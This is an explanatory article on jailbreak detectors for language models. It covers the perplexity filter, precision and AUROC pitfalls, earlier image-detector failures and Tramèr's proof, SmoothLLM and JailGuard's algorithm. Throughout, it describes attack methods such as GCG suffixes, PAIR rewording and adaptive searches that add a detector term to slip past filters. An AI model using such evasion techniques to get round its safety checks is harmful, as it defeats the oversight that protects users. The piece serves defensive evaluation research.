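# Jailbreak detectors that judge one input at a time: JailGuard, CIDER and others, and how they hold up against adaptive attack

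## What a jailbreak detector does and how it is scored

A jailbreak detector is a program that inspects the traffic of a large language model and flags requests that look like attempts to get round the model's safety training. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, for example for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-plays. Others come from automated searches, or from a second language model that rewords a refused request until the target model answers it. Attackers also translate requests into languages in which the safety training is weaker, and they can put part of the attack into a picture if the model is multimodal, meaning that it accepts images as well as text.

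A detector doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add one to a finished model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of such defences, sorts them by whether they sit in front of the model, behind it or inside it. A detector in front of the model reads the prompt and can block it before the model computes an answer. A detector behind the model reads the answer, so a harmless-looking prompt alone does not fool it, but it can't run until the answer exists. A detector inside the model reads the internal activity the prompt produces, so only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.

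Most of the detectors discussed here give each input a numerical score and flag the input when its score passes a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the usual way of choosing the threshold. The developer chooses α, the share of harmless prompts they are willing to flag by mistake. They then compute the score *s(x)* for each prompt *x* in a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold τ at the value that a fraction α of those scores exceed. The detector then flags any prompt *x* for which *s(x)* > τ.

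A detector is scored on its detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate), which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A threshold set for one population of users also transfers poorly to another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads the model's internal state, with a threshold set to give 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, it flagged 23.6% of the harmless ones with the model Llama-2, and from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models.

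### The perplexity filter

One of the earliest detectors for text jailbreaks, the perplexity filter, needs only a language model and a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

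where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; if every token had a probability of one in a thousand, it is 1,000. The filter blocks a prompt whose perplexity exceeds the threshold. A windowed version cuts the prompt into short stretches and flags it if any single stretch scores too high, so that a long ordinary passage cannot dilute a short strange one.

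In 2023, researchers tested the perplexity filter against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that Zou and colleagues had published that year. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, then swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the string is usually gibberish, and its perplexity is very high because each token is improbable given the ones before it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran the filter against GCG attacks on five open models, and at most 1% of the attacks got past it.

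A perplexity filter can't pick out attacks written in ordinary prose, because their words are about as predictable as those in any other prose. Alon and Kamfonas scored 79 hand-written jailbreaks and found perplexities like those of regular text. They then trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. On held-out data it flagged 355 of 359 working GCG prompts but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, although the training data included some hand-written examples. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes for somebody else. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search method that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produces readable text.

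The filter also flags harmless prompts. Program code, mathematics, text in other languages and very short messages can all have high perplexity, and Alon and Kamfonas found regular prompts with ten times the perplexity of the attacks. A typo can also raise perplexity sharply. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding a second "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises its perplexity on GPT-2 from 136.60 to 1,044.97. The best single threshold Alon and Kamfonas found on GPT-2 was about 1,000, so that typo alone would have set off the filter.

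Later tests by other groups showed how much a perplexity filter depends on its threshold. Jain and colleagues had set theirs at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same rule, with windows of ten tokens, for the perplexity filter they compared with their own detector. Their text collection held 4,000 attacks, half jailbreaks and half prompt injections, and 6,000 harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues applied the rule to a different set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, and to nine families of attack.

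| Test | Source of the threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, windowed filter | AdvBench | practically all (GCG only) | 8.87% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, windowed filter | AdvBench | 99.43% | 94.23% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 filter | JailbreakBench | 38% of GCG, none of the other eight families | fewest of the thirteen set-ups tested |

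Zhang and colleagues' filter caught 99.43% of the attacks but let through only 5.77% of the harmless prompts. A program that flagged every input would have done almost as well. Because 40% of the inputs were attacks, 40% of its flags would have been correct, compared with 41.29% of the filter's. Wang and colleagues' filter failed in the opposite way, letting nearly everything through.

The rule explains much of this. A threshold set at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests guarantees that those requests pass when undisguised. Because the rule uses no harmless prompts, it doesn't guarantee that they will pass, and a single odd request in the set can change the threshold greatly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) also points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a rule that gives a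 tolerable threshold with one model may give a useless one with another. The re-test is therefore strong evidence against borrowing a threshold, but weaker evidence against using perplexity to detect gibberish. A filter tuned on the harmless prompts in Zhang and colleagues' own collection would surely have flagged fewer of them, but missed more attacks.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. It depends on the detector's two rates and also on how common attacks are. If π is the share of attacks among all requests,

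$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. About 8% of the 10,890 flagged requests are therefore attacks.

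Detecting every attack would raise precision in this example only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to one in 1,000 would raise it to 47%. At the same frequency of attacks, only about one in 950 flags from the filter that Zhang and colleagues re-tested would be correct.

This is why precision on a test collection is a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where attacks may be far rarer. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an example from outside the jailbreak literature. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two collections in which most or all items were positives. On a third, where 10.5% of items were positives, its precision was 18.3%. The formula above, given that share, predicted 17.7%. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) ask deepfake fraud researchers to report precision together with the base rate they assume,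 a request that would apply equally well to jailbreak papers.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it refuses them all, it turns away eleven harmless requests for each attack it stops. If it only gives them a slower, more careful check, the same detector may be worth having. Jain and colleagues thought that losing one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable for a filter that discards what it flags, but that perplexity might be useful for triggering other defences, or as one sign among several of a malicious user.

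Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at any threshold with an acceptable false positive rate. If every attack scores above 95% of harmless prompts and below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows only 1% false positives lies above every attack and detects none. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder versions of this problem when they tested four detectors on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. Some families had a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false positives were allowed. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated,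 low false positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

Attack success rate measures the whole system: it is the share of attacks that pass every defence and obtain the harmful output or action the attacker wanted. An attack can pass the detector and still fail because the model refuses, so a low attack success rate does not by itself show that the detector works. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 62% of GCG attacks passed the perplexity filter, but only 10% succeeded against the model behind it, Llama-3-8B, compared with 13% without any filter. Averaged over all nine attack families, attack success was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it. The rate also depends on the judge. In this benchmark, another language model, GPT-4o, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

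### What the attacker knows

All of these figures depend heavily on which attacks the testers used and how they obtained them. A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the detector. Most of the numbers above come from static tests, including those for GCG, which optimises its attacks against the language model without taking a perplexity filter into account. An out-of-distribution test uses attacks of a kind absent from the data that the developers used to build or tune the detector. Researchers designed the perplexity filter with GCG in mind, and the eight attack families that evaded it in Wang and colleagues' benchmark suggest that a detector can do much worse on attacks unlike those it was designed for.

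An adaptive attack is designed or searched for with a particular detector in mind. Jain and colleagues tried this on their own filter by adding low perplexity as a second goal of the GCG search and varying its weight. At the largest weight at which the attack still worked, the altered prompts nearly always passed the plain filter, while about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the appended string from twenty tokens to ten raised the attack's average success rate on the models from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed a ten-token window from 17% to 32%. The search could not satisfy both goals well, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign that filters might hold up better for text than they had for images.

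They also said that better search methods could change this, and the methods did improve. The result of the 2023 adaptive test therefore depended on that year's search methods as much as on the filter. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes low perplexity as a property that attack designers sought because filters look for high perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, report that fluent machine-made suffixes can match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary text, though a windowed score may still spike.

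Adaptive attackers differ in how much of the system they can access. A white-box attacker can inspect its internals, such as the weights of the model and the detector, and compute which change to an input would lower the score. A black-box attacker sees only outputs and has to learn by trial and error. Jain and colleagues add an intermediate case, gray-box access, in which key parts of the defence stay secret. Attacks also differ in how much computation they need. The GCG attack that Jain and colleagues used as a benchmark took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. A defence that multiplies this computation has some value even if an attacker with enough resources can still get past it.

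Security testing nevertheless assumes that the attacker knows the design. This rule comes from cryptography and is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. A detector's design is hard to keep secret because researchers publish their methods, often with code, and staff change jobs. An attacker who can submit prompts and see which ones the system blocks can work out much of the rest. Once the principle behind a detector leaks, the company cannot replace it the way it would replace a password. And if attackers who had never heard of the detector fail to beat it, the test cannot show whether the detector is strong or just unfamiliar to them.

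Jain and colleagues object to extending this assumption to white-box access, and call white-box robustness an aspiration for language models. They argue that ChatGPT's weights are secret, and that anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away without needing a jailbreak. That is a fair argument about weights, but it doesn't undermine the assumption that attackers know a defense's design. An attacker may know that a system uses a perplexity filter without having the filter's parameters. Keeping the parameters secret also has a poor record. Jain and colleagues note that attackers had already beaten detectors for manipulated images without having the detectors' weights.

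Everything described so far is an isolated-sample detector, meaning that its verdict depends only on the current input, or on copies made from it, and not on any other request. The perplexity filter is one example. JailGuard, by Zhang and colleagues, is another. It runs the model several times and compares the answers, but only on altered copies of the prompt being checked. A filter that reads a whole conversation is a borderline case, because it uses earlier turns but nothing from the user's other conversations. The lack of memory matters most under adaptive attack. A prompt has the same chance of passing whether it is the sender's first attempt or the thousandth variation on one the detector has just blocked, whereas a monitor that compares requests could use the repeated attempts as evidence.

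## Ten image detectors broken in 2017, and a proof about detection

Researchers built detectors for adversarial images several years before anyone built one for jailbreaks, and the image detectors have a poor record. An adversarial image, or adversarial example, is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker computes which way to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, a procedure called gradient descent. To keep the image looking the same, the attacker limits the distance between the original image *x* and the altered image *x′*. Two common measures of this distance are L2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and L∞, the largest change to any single pixel.

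By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label doctored images correctly had failed, so researchers turned to detecting the images instead. This looked easier because a detector can reject a doctored image without knowing what it shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them.

### The detectors and the attackers

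Each detector relied on some property that seemed to separate adversarial images from natural ones:

- Three used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial images. Two of these networks looked at the picture, and one looked at the activity in the classifier's inner layers.
- Three used principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a mixture of components ordered by how much they vary. The usual idea was that attacks rely on components that natural images barely use.
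- Two used statistics. One tested whether a whole batch of images came from the same distribution as natural images. The other, kernel density estimation, measured how closely an image's inner-layer activity resembled that of training images with the same label.
- Two disturbed the process to see whether the label survived. One blurred the picture. The other used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and flagged images whose labels varied from run to run.

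Carlini and Wagner tested them on MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how the developers trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the same images fool the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to the detector.

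Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class classifier. On MNIST this flagged 98.5% of the images made by a zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the eleven-class classifier, and it succeeded every time. The altered images were on average only 10% further from the originals than those that fooled the undefended classifier (an L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05). An attacker with limited knowledge, who made the images on a substitute classifier, succeeded 98% of the time, the same as with no defence. Grosse and colleagues had made no claims about CIFAR-10, where the detector had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of the zero-knowledge attacks.

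Metzen and colleagues' detector, a network applied to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with simple, fast attacks. It did badly against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, even when that attack wasn't designed to evade it. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the attack images and flagged 28% of natural ones. They found this detector very hard to train, and they had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the code wasn't public, so some of the zero-knowledge results may understate how well the originals worked. This matters less for the perfect-knowledge attack, which beat this detector completely with invisible changes to the images.

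The dropout detector held up best. It caught 75% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The first perfect-knowledge attack also failed, with the detector still flagging 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own formula, whose values varied so widely in size that gradient descent made little progress. They replaced it with a search for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all mislabel the same way, and this fooled the detector 98% of the time. The attack needed much larger changes to the images than it would have without the detector. The changes were close to visible on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they were about five times larger than without the detector, but still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. JailGuard later applied a related idea to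 prompts.

### The detector becomes part of the search

The attack on an undefended classifier looks for the image *x′* that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

where $\ell(x')$ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and *c* balances that goal against staying close to the original. To beat the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner added one term:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big(\ell(x') + \ell_{\text{det}}(x')\big)$$

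The new term is positive until the detector's score looks normal, and then it is zero. The rest of the search stays the same. If the attacker can compute how the detector's score changes with each pixel, the search can lower that score along with the other terms. Adding a second neural network to protect the first is therefore a weak defence, since both have the same kind of weakness. The altered image usually has to differ more from the original to get past the detector as well, but on CIFAR-10 the difference never had to be large enough for a person to notice.

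Carlini and Wagner found that the supposed marks of adversarial images came from particular attacks or datasets and were not unavoidable. One of the component-based detectors worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its digits are nearly always exactly zero, and the usual attacks made them slightly positive. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. The kernel density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image resembled the training data more than the original did 80% of the time. Many of the developers had also tested only against quick attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, whose inventors meant it to illustrate a point about neural networks, not to be a strong attack.

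Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Such a property may still exist, but people have kept looking for one without much luck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that anyone proposing a defence should also try an adaptive attack on it. Developers began to run these tests themselves, often badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

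One reason is that attacking a detector well is harder than attacking a classifier. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that a search that adds together the two goals of fooling the classifier and passing the detector tends to waste its limited pixel changes on one of them. It may produce an image that passes the detector easily but that the classifier still labels correctly. Their search works on whichever goal is still unmet and adjusts each step so that it doesn't undo progress on the other. They used it to beat four detectors, including the honeypot defence, which plants weaknesses in a classifier so that attacks exploiting them leave a recognisable trace. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded; Bryniarski and colleagues got 100% within the same limit on pixel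 changes. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an earlier attack on the same detector that used only simple variations on standard methods and took two and a half hours from first opening the code.

Training a detector on attacks aimed at it helps. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network as a detector, using images that both fooled the classifier and challenged the detector. It did substantially better than older kinds of detector under direct attack with limits on L∞ distance. But with thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean images, it still missed 57% of the adversarial images for CIFAR-10. When the attacker measured distance by L2, which the training hadn't covered, it missed about 96%.

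### Tramèr's proof

These failures might suggest that detecting adversarial examples is no easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2022) proved a version of this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He showed that a robust detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

In his setting the detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it gives *x* the right label and, for every image within ε of *x*, either gives the right label or rejects. Now suppose that somebody hands over an altered image *x̂*, at most ε/2 from an original *x* that nobody but the attacker has seen. The new classifier works as follows:

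1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search has something to find, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. It might come across some other accepted image *x′* first. But the distance from *x* to *x′* can't exceed the length of a detour through *x̂* (this is the triangle inequality), so

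$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

A robust detector either rejects or correctly labels any image within ε of *x*. It accepted *x′*, so its label for *x′* is correct. The same argument applies to the first step, since *x̂* is also within ε of *x*. So if the detector is robust on 75% of images at distance ε, the new classifier is robust on at least 75% of them at distance ε/2.

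Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender uses only the messages 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two digits flipped by noise, but can correct only half as many, a single digit, by choosing the nearer message.

This classifier is too slow to use in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second step has to search a region of a 3,072-dimensional space, using a detector that is typically a deep neural network. Gradient descent might often find an accepted image, but the proof requires the search to succeed whenever such an image exists, and no efficient method can guarantee that. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, and checking this takes an equally slow search.

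The construction is useful for checking claims about detectors, because researchers have studied robust classification long enough to know roughly what is achievable. A claim about a detector at distance ε can be compared with the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. If a paper gave separate error rates, he calculated the robust accuracy it implied by subtracting the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which if anything understates the claim. For example, Raghuram and colleagues had reported up to 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% ordinary error, at an L2 distance of 4. That implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

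For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier far better than any then known, though none of the papers claimed one. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. Raghuram's group had tried adaptive ones, but their MNIST results were even stranger, because they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have used changes that large to turn one digit into another.

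The proof doesn't show that any of these results are wrong, because the classifier it yields is slow, and slow robust classifiers might be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr says nobody knows whether they are, but he points to evidence that robustness is limited more by a shortage of training data than of computation. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit his result well. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector was provably robust on 37% at 8/255. Doubling the distance is a real gain, so detection does help, but much less than the published detection rates suggested.

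### What carries over to prompts

The argument about the attacker's search applies almost unchanged to prompts. An attacker can search for prompts that lower a jailbreak detector's score, as Jain and colleagues did with the perplexity filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks beat most of the language-model defences in its re-test. The search is harder with text, because the attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't change a word slightly, as one can a pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that people still find better jailbreaks by hand than automated searches do. This makes text detectors harder to test properly. A failed automated attack is weaker evidence about the worst case for a text detector than for an image detector, because a skilled person might still get past the text detector by hand.

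Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to jailbreaks. It needs a measure of distance under which every input near the original should get the same label, and jailbreaks have no agreed measure of this kind. Counting the words that differ between two prompts doesn't work, because "how do I defuse a bomb" and "how do I build a bomb" differ by a single word but call for different answers, while a translation of either may share no words with it. Researchers had a reason to limit the changes to images because, as Rando and colleagues point out, turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to stay close to anything, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Even for images, the theorem covers only distances that obey the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual way of measuring attacks that paste a patch onto a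 picture.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes a different limit, which requires the attacker's text to be reasonably fluent. This makes attacks easier to compare, but the proof still doesn't apply because it requires a distance between two prompts, and fluency is a property of one. Open-ended answers are a separate obstacle. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) explains that detecting a bad input and answering it correctly are equivalent tasks when there are only a few possible labels, but that there is no clear formal link between them when a model generates text. For some generative tasks, detection is provably harder than answering correctly.

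A limit on how far an attacker can alter a picture suits some attacks on multimodal models better than others. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to make models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 interpret pictures differently from how a person would. Their attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in tests of misidentifying people and evading content filters. The limit makes sense for these attacks because the picture has to look innocent to people, but someone attempting a jailbreak can usually send any picture.

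A theorem about prompt filters themselves rests on different grounds. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. Assuming such puzzles exist, the paper constructs a language model that opens them and follows the instructions inside. An attacker can then seal a harmful request in a prompt that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may behave in a contrived way, but they add that attackers have exploited cryptographic weaknesses that once looked just as artificial. The theorem rules out a recipe for fast filters that would work for every possible language model, but it doesn't settle whether a particular filter can protect a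 particular deployed model.

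## JailGuard: comparing the model's answers to altered copies of a prompt

JailGuard checks a prompt by making eight altered copies, having the protected model answer them all, and flagging the prompt if the answers differ too much. This makes it far slower than the filters in Ball and colleagues' theorem, which run much faster than the model they protect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues described a first version in *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection* (2023) and tested it on 304 inputs. In their 2025 paper, they tested a revised version on 11,000.

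JailGuard is based on the premise that attacks are more fragile than harmless inputs. A jailbreak depends on particular features, such as a string of tokens found by search or an elaborate role-play. If random changes damage those features, the model goes back to refusing. A request for a pancake recipe, by contrast, still gets a recipe if the request contains a few typos. Altered copies of an attack should therefore get a mixture of compliance and refusal, while altered copies of a harmless prompt should get similar answers.

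### SmoothLLM

The first evidence for this premise came from GCG's gibberish suffixes. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed some of the characters in suffixes that GCG had found for two open models. The unaltered suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. With some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters brought the success rate below 1%.

Robey and colleagues built a defence, SmoothLLM, on this finding. They adapted it from randomized smoothing, which protects an image classifier by adding noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common label. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt and changes *q*% of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered characters or overwriting one continuous stretch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence has no information about where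 a suffix is or whether there is one. The model answers every copy. A judge, which can be as simple as a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", then labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

If α is the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that the defence works is

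$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to 99.4%. With α = 0.4 it is 37%, slightly worse than using one altered copy. Voting helps detect attacks that most random changes break, but lowers detection of the rest.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that each suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning the attack fails exactly when *k* or more characters of the suffix have changed. The average GCG prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Nearly every copy will therefore fail to jailbreak the model if *k* is 5, but few will fail if *k* is 12.

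This assumption rarely holds, according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra's *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). They measured GCG and PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to reword requests. As more characters changed, the success rate fell gradually and did not drop to zero at any particular point. On one curve they fitted for GCG on Llama-2, the success rate is still 9.7% after ten changes and levels off at about 4%. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after *k* changes the attack still works with probability at most ε. This multiplies their lower bound on α by 1 − ε. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but a developer has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee covers only attacks that behave like those.

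In Robey and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of GCG attacks succeeded on either open model when SmoothLLM used scattered replacements and more than six copies. Even two copies cut the success rate on Vicuna from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on the kind of change. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

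They also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which it can't compute through random character changes, so they ran it against a stand-in that smooths over tokens and then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is modest evidence of robustness, because the dropout detector for images also withstood Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack but failed against their second.

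The random changes also make the model less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

Judging answers by refusal phrases also causes problems. When SmoothLLM altered 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which some judges count as a successful jailbreak. Refusal phrases are even less useful against prompt injection, because when the injected instruction fails, the model carries out its original task and its answer contains no refusal. JailGuard avoids most of these problems by comparing the answers with each other.

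### How JailGuard reaches a verdict

For each input, JailGuard does the following:

1. It makes *N* altered copies of the input. The default is *N* = 8.
2. It has the protected model answer each copy.
3. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, the vector $V_i$, by looking up a vector for each word in a standard language-processing library and taking the average.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. This is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

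$$S_{i,j}=\frac{V_i\cdot V_j}{\|V_i\|\,\|V_j\|}$$

5. It divides each row of the resulting *N* × *N* table by the row's sum, so that the entries of row *i* add up to 1. Call the rescaled row $Q_i$.
6. It computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between every two rows:

$$D_{i,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

7. It flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches the threshold θ, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

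KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The rows aren't really probabilities, but after step 5 they have the form of a probability distribution as long as no similarity is negative. Row *i* describes how similar answer *i* is to each of the answers, so an answer that differs from the rest gets an unusual row.

JailGuard flags any input for which every answer contains a refusal phrase, even if the divergence is below the threshold. Otherwise, an attack would pass if the alterations made all eight copies fail, because the model's refusals would resemble each other and the divergence would be close to zero. The rule also flags harmless requests that the model always refuses, although their senders wouldn't have got an answer anyway.

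A small example with three copies shows how the calculation works. The similarities are made up for illustration. Suppose the model complies with the first two copies and refuses the third. The two compliant answers have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the refusal:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.3\\0.9&1&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row adds up to 2.2 and the third to 1.6. Dividing by these sums gives $Q_1$ = (0.455, 0.409, 0.136) and $Q_3$ = (0.188, 0.188, 0.625). With natural logarithms,

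$$D_{1,3}=0.455\ln\frac{0.455}{0.188}+0.409\ln\frac{0.409}{0.188}+0.136\ln\frac{0.136}{0.625}\approx 0.51$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two rows, and $D_{3,1}$ is about 0.64. Either value is more than 25 times the text threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. The two compliant answers diverge from each other by only 0.005.

Now suppose all three answers say nearly the same thing, with similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98. The largest divergence is about 0.0006, so the prompt passes.

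Real values can lie much closer to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues give three example attacks with divergences of 1.12, 0.22 and 0.05. They also describe a harmless request that some other detectors blocked, which asked for web-page code imitating a "fake chatbot". Its divergences ranged from 0.002 to 0.013.

JailGuard can flag a prompt because of one odd answer out of eight. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.74 to them, the largest divergence is 0.021 and JailGuard flags the prompt. If the similarity is 0.75, the divergence is just under 0.02 and the prompt passes. This sensitivity to a single answer is the main practical difference between JailGuard and a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which SmoothLLM altered eight copies of a role-play jailbreak. The attack failed on only one copy, so the vote let it through, but JailGuard caught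 it using its own alterations.

The same rule limits how many copies are worth making. Extra copies make an attack more likely to produce at least one refusal, but they also raise the chance of an unusual answer to a harmless prompt. In a test on 1,000 text inputs, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the detection rate from 66.25% to 100%. For most kinds of alteration, however, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell.

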